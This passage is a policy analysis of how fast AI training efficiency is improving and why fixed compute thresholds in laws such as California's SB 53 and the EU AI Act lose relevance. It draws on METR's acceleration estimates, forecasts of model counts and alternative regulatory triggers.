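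Half of the innovations also need not account for half of the efficiency gain. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations to develop. Many of these do the same mathematics in a way that suits the hardware better, so they make training faster or cheaper but do little to reduce the number of operations. They matter much less than the Transformer does for a law based on FLOP.

Scale dependence strengthens Barnett's finding in one respect. Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, but the Transformer, which its developers could have found under either cap, accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. A cap on research that did not limit commercial training runs would have preserved very little of the compute advantage that better methods reduce.

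If a cap also applied to those training runs, the finding would be weaker because some efficiency gains depend on scale. Developers could have discovered the Transformer but could not have used it at the scale where it helps most. Using Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents, a hundredfold cut in compute reduces the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of about 3.6. Researchers might also have missed some improvements, such as the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, which makes almost no difference at around 10^19 FLOP.

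The compute used to develop each innovation has also grown, by Barnett's estimate about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took negligible compute. The speed of the hardware grew 2.1-fold a year, but performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold, so cheaper chips do not explain the increase. Ideas may be getting harder to find, but researchers may also have run larger experiments simply because they had more chips.

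If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A cap at GPT-2's level would then probably block well over half of new innovations, unless researchers found ways to test them with less compute.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that progress is speeding up comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

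METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models and methods of analysis METR uses. Other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

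Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady rate of progress. The scores of Anthropic's internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

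Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. According to the redaction notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz says the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it cautions that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

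The acceleration may have become important before the assessment began. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's headline figure measures growth in capability, which comes from both larger training runs and better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, makes this argument in a separate article, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

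Suppose compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, which together has the effect of nine times as much compute. Progress twice as fast would multiply this effective compute by 81 in a year. If compute still grows only threefold, efficiency must grow 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods would improve three times as fast as before. Cotra's rough estimate is two to three times as fast.

Cotra assumes that labor and compute for experiments contribute equally to new methods. With the same compute, researchers would therefore need a four- to ninefold boost in labor to make progress two to three times as fast. They would also use up the easiest ideas sooner, which raises the required boost further, to perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic employees have informally reported a boost of about twelvefold from internal models. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but people often misjudge how much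 a tool speeds up their work.

Diminishing returns could therefore end the acceleration unless the help from AI keeps growing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli simulated progress with fixed compute and human labor, and it kept accelerating in 49% of cases. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

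### Three rates for the next two years

A forecast for a legal threshold should cover all training, because laws such as California's count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training. The natural starting point is therefore Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain per year for all training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Barnett's baseline of threefold per year comes from the 2024 regression, which covers only initial training.

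| Forecast | Gain per year | Compute needed for the same result after two years | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1/4 | Training runs nearly stop growing, and post-training adds little |
| Central | 10 | 1/100 | Runs keep growing, and the recent rate continues |
| High | 50 | 1/2,500 | AI assistance speeds up progress across the industry |

The low rate is close to Forethought's 1.9-fold a year at fixed compute. That figure relies heavily on the Transformer, so progress could be even slower if researchers find no comparable replacement and better data and post-training contribute little.

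The central rate assumes that diminishing returns and AI assistance roughly cancel out. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold annual gains, which he guesses come from companies comparing new models with their previous methods. The rumors fit Ho's estimate but add little support to it. Someone interested only in initial training could use threefold a year instead, which would cut the compute needed to a ninth after two years.

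The high rate can start from the tenfold annual gain. If progress everywhere became 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's figure for all developers, the annual gain would be 10^1.4, or about 25-fold. With the figure for Anthropic, 1.9 times, it would be about 79-fold. The high rate of 50-fold lies between these two results and matches the top of Ho's interval. By Cotra's reasoning, efficiency could grow faster than this, because METR's figures also include the contribution of compute.

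These rates should not be extended much beyond two years. After five years, the low rate would mean a 32-fold gain and the high rate a gain of more than 300 million-fold, a range too wide to be useful for choosing a threshold.

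## What efficiency gains do to a fixed compute threshold

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but a legal threshold stays the same. If methods improve threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take a tenth of that in about two years, and a new model could then have that ability without crossing the American thresholds. Training runs are also growing, so the number of models above each threshold rises every year, even as the compute needed for familiar abilities falls below it.

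### How quickly an ability drops below a threshold

Let *T* be the training compute that an ability needs today, and let *g* be the annual efficiency gain. After *t* years, the ability needs:

compute = *T* / *g*^*t*

The time until it needs less than a threshold *L* is:

*t* = ln(*T* / *L*) / ln *g*

The table applies both formulas to an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, using the rates from earlier sections.

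| Annual gain | Source of the rate | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Years until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | MILP software, about 2001–2020 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 11.6 |
| 2 | Low forecast | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 |
| 2.1 | Language models to 2023, revised estimate | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.1 |
| 3 | Initial training to 2023, central estimate | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 |
| 10 | Central forecast for all training | 10^24 | 1.0 |
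| 50 | High forecast | 4 × 10^22 | 0.6 |

If AI training improved only as fast as MILP solvers, a threshold could stand for more than a decade before the ability it originally marked could be reached with a tenth of the compute. At any of the rates estimated for large language models, that takes less than four years. The timing is less uncertain than the rate because it depends on the logarithm of *g*. The high forecast of *g* is 25 times the low one, but it shortens the time to a tenfold reduction by a factor of only 5.6.

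Efficiency gains bring an ability below a fixed compute threshold sooner if it first appears just above the threshold. An ability that takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would need less than 10^26 after about eight months if efficiency triples each year, or after less than four months if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

As training becomes more efficient, developers can build more capable models while staying under a fixed threshold. If efficiency triples every year, then in two years a model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP will be able to do what would take almost 9 × 10^26 FLOP today. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, lawmakers would have to divide it each year by *g*, the factor by which efficiency grows annually.

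Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the European threshold, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. If efficiency triples each year, matching GPT-4 in December 2026 would take about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If efficiency doubles each year, it would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still less than a sixth of the threshold.

Historical rates of efficiency improvement may be too low for 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' error in predicting text from OpenAI's own codebase has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so efficiency may not have improved seven times faster.

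### When the gain depends on scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Suppose instead that a new method cuts the compute needed tenfold at 10^26 FLOP, and that its advantage grows in proportion to *C*^0.28, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

| Compute with the old method | With a constant tenfold gain | Scale-dependent gain | With the scale-dependent gain |
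|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.4 | 6.9 × 10^22 |
| 10^25 | 10^24 | 5.2 | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 | 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 10^26 | 19 | 5.2 × 10^25 |

The compute needed for an ability that used to take 10^27 FLOP falls exactly to the American thresholds with a constant gain, and to about half of them with the scale-dependent gain. Rates measured on small models can therefore make a high threshold look more durable than it is. At Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale estimate of about 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes nearly six years, compared with 3.1 years at the rate they extrapolated to a large run.

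Scale dependence also slows the fall in the compute needed for any one ability. Suppose researchers find a second method with the same pattern of gains over the first. An ability that originally took 10^26 FLOP now takes 10^25 with the first method, and at that scale the second method reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 5.2. Together the two methods reduce it by a factor of 52, rather than the 100 that two tenfold gains would give.

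### How many models will cross the thresholds

Better methods let developers reproduce existing abilities with less compute than the threshold, but developers with larger budgets also train new models that exceed it. Kumar and Manning forecast in April 2025 that developers would have released between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Their method starts from the world's total supply of compute for AI and divides it among models. They assumed this supply grows about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is an average that gives the 3.4-fold estimate described earlier three times the weight of the 6.3-fold growth they found in past training compute. They then assigned 40% of the supply to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.

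Kumar and Manning divided the training share among models using a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest received about 90% of the compute, and those in the next factor of ten received about 9%. The result depends heavily on the largest model's share of the total. If that share is half, at most two models can be that large, but if it is 5%, up to 20 can be. They varied this share between 5% and 50% over 1,000 simulations.

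The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The counts are cumulative.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The laws may cover fewer or more models than the forecast counts. The European rules don't apply to a model available only in China, for example, and video generators may not count as general-purpose models. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model and may take on duties of their own. It also relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some that are less well known.

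Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast on the largest training run instead of the total supply of compute. It multiplies expected spending on that run by hardware performance per dollar and training length, and projects that the largest run will grow 4.6-fold a year. Its central forecast is about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and over 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts use the same database, so an error in it would affect both.

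#### How the forecast has fared

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the number of large models in each year from 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their 90% intervals. This is a weak test because they built the method using data from the same years.

Later counts are a fairer but incomplete test of the forecast. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from around the middle of 2025, and 22 more that might be above it. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64, so the list had already reached the bottom of that range. But the lower end was easy to reach, because about 30 such models were known when Kumar and Manning published. Only two listed models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, though several others have no numerical estimate.

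No complete count for 2026 appears to be public. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the European threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning expected between zero and five models above 10^27 calculations by the end of 2026. Their forecast also fits the New York Times figure for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10^27 (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

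The forecast's assumption that compute for AI would grow 4.1-fold a year may have been too high. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. If compute for AI grew 3.3-fold a year, there would be about half as much after three years as the forecast assumes. Developers could partly make up for this by using their chips more fully or devoting more of them to training.

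Outsiders also have trouble telling which models to count as above the threshold. When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch AI often infers it from test scores. On models whose training compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore weak evidence that a model exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

### Too wide and too narrow at the same time

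The next table shows the median forecast for models above 10^26 FLOP alongside the falling compute requirement for an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, assuming efficiency triples each year.

| End of year | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Compute needed for the 2025 ability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 10^26 |
| 2026 | 24 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2027 | 47 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | 81 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

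By 2028 the threshold could cover too many models for a law meant to apply only to the most advanced ones. The medians imply that about 34 new models will cross 10^26 FLOP that year. Kumar and Manning expect only about 15 new models a year to fall within a factor of ten of the largest, a number that barely changes from 2025 to 2028. More than half of the new models above the threshold would then have less than a tenth of the largest model's training compute. Kumar and Manning warn that covering this many models could strain regulators and burden many developers.

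The threshold would also cover too few models for a law meant to include every model with the 2025 ability. The medians imply that about 14 new models in 2028 will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Each would have more than enough compute to reach that ability if its developer used up-to-date methods, but none would be a frontier model under the state laws. Other models would reach that ability with less than 10^25 FLOP and also fall outside the European presumption.

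These two complaints depend on different views of the law's purpose. A model far behind the 2028 frontier may still be more capable than anything available in 2025, so its distance from the frontier does not make it safe. If the 2025 level of ability was dangerous, the extra models above the threshold belong under the law. The models below the threshold are a problem only if that ability was dangerous.

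Differences between developers can cause both errors even when no time passes. Suppose one company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and ordinary methods. Another uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP and methods six times as efficient, so its model matches one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and ordinary methods. The law covers only the weaker model. A sixfold difference is plausible, since the "secret sauce" study found much larger differences between developers.

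### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. More people can afford to train a model with an existing ability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). The paper's measure of efficiency includes cheaper hardware as well as better methods.

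Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, and three developers have fixed training budgets of 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the largest developer reaches the ability in one year, the middle one in 5.2 years and the smallest in 9.4. By the time the middle developer reaches it, the largest can train a model that would take 3 × 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, so it keeps its hundredfold advantage even as the ability spreads.

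The delay between two developers depends on the ratio of their budgets:

delay = ln(larger budget / smaller budget) / ln *g*

For a hundredfold difference in budgets, the delay is 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year and two years if it improves tenfold. If the budgets are fixed in dollars, cheaper hardware shortens the delay further. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years. Combined with a threefold annual efficiency gain, that gives a total gain of about 4.2-fold a year and cuts the delay to 3.2 years.

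In practice, leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, so the delay may be longer. Methods that give larger gains at larger scale also favor them. With the hypothetical method from the earlier table, a developer with 10^26 FLOP could match a run about 25 times as large that didn't use it, while one with 10^23 FLOP could match a run only 1.7 times as large. But if performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for recognizing handwritten digits, the leader soon has little left to gain and others catch up.

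A compute threshold handles the performance effect better than the access effect. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in models from the largest investors in compute, so overseeing those few companies can address the most severe risks for a time. But the access effect eventually brings the same abilities to people whom no practical threshold would cover. To keep up with it, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold every year until it applied to small companies, university groups and finally individuals, whereas following the frontier would require raising it as training runs grew.

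Pilz and colleagues therefore treat the delay as time to prepare. A leading developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can warn the government and help build defenses before others can train a similar model. In cybersecurity, for example, a stronger model might find software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. In biology, defense may be much harder, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one.

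The delay disappears if the leading developer publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them, since others can then use the model without training it. Some dangerous abilities may never require a large training run. DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a millionth of the American thresholds, and Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

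### Gains that training compute leaves out

Even an accurate count of training operations doesn't include improvements that users make after training. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Google DeepMind, call these "non-model gains" and argue that they weaken rules based on a model's abilities before release.

One source of such gains is extra computation when a model is used, such as writing a longer chain of reasoning or making many attempts at a problem and combining the best parts. Using a technique of this kind, a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

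Running a model on a task takes very little computation compared with a training run. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so if a user runs it a thousand times on a difficult task instead of once, at a million tokens per attempt, the total is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is two-millionths of 10^26 FLOP, which would be negligible even if the law counted it.

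Tools can also extend what a model does. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in real software. Goemans and colleagues also mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built an elaborate hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025. Such systems add nothing to the underlying model's training compute. They cost little compared with training a frontier model, and anyone can copy a published design.

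Access to restricted information may bring further gains. A government could combine a model with classified data or a list of undisclosed software flaws, which the developer could not have used in its tests. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved results as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. If better training methods raise efficiency threefold a year, they would take more than six years to produce the same gain. But few organizations hold such data, and its secrecy makes the effect hard to estimate.

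Distillation can also bring a model below a legal threshold. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, then trains a smaller one on the large model's outputs with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law counts only the second run, the smaller model falls below the American thresholds, although its abilities depend on both runs. California's definition does not mention compute used to train a separate model that supplied the data. If the same company trained both models, the large one is still subject to the law, but a company that trains on the outputs of someone else's model may never cross the threshold.

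California's definition counts reinforcement learning, but a rule based on pretraining loss would leave it out. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

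Gains made outside the model still depend on the model. Goemans and colleagues report that extra computation when a model is used did little until reinforcement learning trained models to benefit from it. Complicated systems of tools and agents may also gain more from a better model. Training compute therefore remains some guide to which models people can turn into dangerous systems. Goemans and colleagues want other rules to supplement model-based ones rather than replace them.

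### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a wire report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, carried the statement. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute, that some models had used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP, and that much recent progress had come from better algorithms.

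According to a clarification reported on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), the figure includes post-training, which makes it roughly comparable with California's total.

The disclosure is strong evidence that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss models at the frontier. California does not require a transparency report for a model below that threshold, however capable the model is. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if it has trained any model above the threshold. In Europe, a model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would still be above the threshold for systemic risk.

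Leading models released in the same year can differ widely in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the American thresholds, while some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier are below them. Anthropic's most capable models may be among those above 10^26 FLOP, so this gap doesn't show that its methods are ten times as efficient.

Anthropic did not say which models were above the threshold or publish a total for each. Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. Nesov had previously estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, so the disclosure suggests that even a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from a Mythos model. If so, Opus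 4.8's own total would understate the compute behind its abilities, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's figures include any of the Mythos model's training.

McCandlish's statement was surprising partly because Anthropic had expected much larger runs. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger". Some probably are, but most of the 2026 models still fell below 10^26 FLOP.

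Efficiency gains also matter for proposed international agreements. backslashN points out that some would monitor large computing clusters and assume that smaller ones could not produce dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both the training compute and the efficiency gain are guesses, and on the same assumptions another threefold gain would reduce the requirement to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

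The disclosure can't show how quickly efficiency is improving, because it gives only an upper limit for an unnamed group of models. Some of them may be below 10^26 FLOP because lawmakers set the threshold high, not because better methods reduced the compute they needed. Measuring the rate would require the exact training compute of two equally capable models from different years. If one took 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and the other took 5 × 10^25 a year later, the gain would be fourfold, provided neither had learned from a larger model.

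## Choosing a legal trigger that stays useful as efficiency improves

Lawmakers have several alternatives to a fixed compute threshold, but each lacks some of its advantages. A capability test measures what lawmakers worry about, but a developer cannot run it until the model exists. Revenue is easy to check but does not separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The most promising approach is to use an easily measured trigger to select models for examination, then base the developer's duties on the results.

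### Four tests for a trigger

California's statute already includes criteria for judging a trigger. Every year, starting no later than January 1, 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. In doing so it must consider three practical questions:

- Can a developer tell, before it trains or deploys a model, whether the law will cover it?
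- Is the test simple to apply?
- Can someone other than the developer verify the answer?

The department accepted public comments until June 1, 2026. Anyone relying on the current definitions should check whether its first recommendations have come out.

A fourth test, equally important for a law that may stay in force for years, is whether the trigger still covers the intended models after two years of efficiency gains.

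Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which models lawmakers want to cover. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the department must keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests raising the threshold as training runs grow. But the statute also includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. A law aimed at that risk would have to lower the threshold as methods improve.

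### A fixed threshold as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for keeping a compute threshold. A developer can estimate training compute from its plans with little effort before a run starts, and a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing how the model works. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out most small developers. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the law will generally end up with a weaker model.

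Heim and Koessler want the threshold to have a limited role. Crossing it should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The evaluation results should then determine which precautions the developer must take. A regulator could require some precautions immediately, but the developer should be able to drop any that prove unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also recommends using the threshold as a filter and having a way to update it.

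The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Much of the later evidence supports her argument. Small models have matched larger ones by using more computation per answer, developers differ greatly in efficiency, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for the current legal definitions of frontier AI. It notes that the Biden administration first used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it.

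Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper overlooks the purpose of a threshold, which is to filter models for later evaluation. The threshold does not have to measure risk, because the evaluation can do that. This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. If 20 harmless models and five dangerous ones cross it, evaluations can clear the 20, at some cost to their developers, leaving the five for closer attention.

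But the reply does not help with a sixth dangerous model that stays below the threshold, because the law never requires anyone to evaluate it. Efficiency gains produce this kind of error. Heim and Koessler recognize the problem and expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but at the tenfold annual gain now estimated for all training, a threshold could be out of date before a legislature finishes amending it. A fixed threshold of 10^26 therefore fails the fourth test, although it passes the three practical tests better than almost any alternative.

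#### What to count

How long a threshold stays useful also depends on which operations it counts. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the initial training run. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added around 1% to total training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Other companies often did the fine-tuning, and recalculating the total after every modification would have been impractical.

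Those reasons have weakened now that leading developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on initial training and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold, but a law with the same threshold that counted only initial training would not cover the model. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after initial training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute.

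California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, proposed a separate rule for modified models. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, using more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model, subject to its own requirements. A model fine-tuned with less compute would have counted as a derivative of the original. This approach saves developers from recalculating everything after a small change, but it adds a second threshold that efficiency gains can also make obsolete.

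Distillation is harder to handle. New York's original frontier AI law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed that provision when the state adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Counting the compute behind a model's training data would cover distilled models only if the developer knew that total, and a company that trains on another company's outputs usually would not know it.

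### A lower threshold

Lawmakers could instead lower the threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOP, the same figure the European Union uses. This tenfold reduction would cover many of the models McCandlish described and keep the practical advantages of counting operations.

At annual efficiency gains between threefold and tenfold, it would keep them covered for only one to two years.

The objection from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, concerns smaller developers. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, compared with about $113 million for 10^26. Many startups can raise $11 million, and if chip performance per dollar doubles in two years, the 10^25 run will cost less than $6 million. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 also puts about twice as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26.

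The strength of the objection depends on what a developer must do after crossing the threshold. A company that can spend $11 million on one training run might manage to notify the regulator and run a standard set of tests, but annual audits and a full risk-management framework could be too much. California already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and keeping that revenue condition alongside the compute threshold would answer much of the objection. A small developer with a dangerous model would then face only the lighter duties, unless its test results could trigger the heavier ones.

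### Thresholds that change over time

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without passing a new one. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 51(3), which grants this power, mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, so any change needs another law. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

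The rate of efficiency growth matters because legal thresholds take time to update. Suppose a regulator calculates a new threshold in January and the change takes effect a year later. By the end of its first year in force, the threshold will be based on two-year-old estimates. It will be nine times too high for its original purpose if efficiency triples each year, and 100 times too high if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

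A regulator could use a forecast to account for the delay, but over two years the low and high forecasts give thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 600.

A statute could also reduce the threshold automatically, for example by dividing it by three every January. Developers would know every future threshold in advance, which satisfies the first practical test. But after five years the threshold would be about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A training run of that size costs less than $500,000 at today's prices, so the law would cover university groups and very small companies.

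Heim and Koessler give reasons to raise or lower a compute threshold. More efficient training methods favor lowering it. But regulators might raise it if they learn that models above it pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings too many small developers under the law. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well institutions can withstand attacks and failures. A formula based only on efficiency would leave out these factors.

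California's choices may also depend on Congress. The statute directs the department to align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same 10^26 threshold.

#### Following the largest training runs

If the aim is to follow the frontier, lawmakers could set the threshold as a fraction of the largest recent training run. Setting it at one tenth should keep the number of models covered manageable, since Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest.

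GPT-6 Astra's total of nearly 10^27 FLOP would put such a threshold at about 10^26 today. If the largest run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the threshold will reach about 2.1 × 10^27 in two years. If efficiency improves threefold a year over the same period, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 1.1 × 10^25. A model could therefore have that ability with about 1/190 of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

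A relative threshold therefore works well for overseeing the leading companies but badly for containing a particular danger. It is also harder to verify than a fixed number, because developers rarely disclose how much training compute they use. A regulator would need confidential reports from every leading developer and would have to publish the threshold before each year began, so that developers would not have to guess how much compute their rivals were using.

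### Capability tests

A capability test could check whether a model can find and exploit serious software flaws, or help a novice make a biological weapon. The result does not depend on how much compute the developer used, so a fixed capability threshold applies equally to efficient and inefficient models. No other trigger considered here directly measures the ability the law is meant to address.

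The Center for Data Innovation, a policy research organization, wants Congress to adopt this approach. It proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in consultation with industry, define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks and regularly update the definition. It hopes this will keep the category small. It is mainly concerned that current laws impose a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, though it also recognizes that a narrow definition can miss dangerous models.

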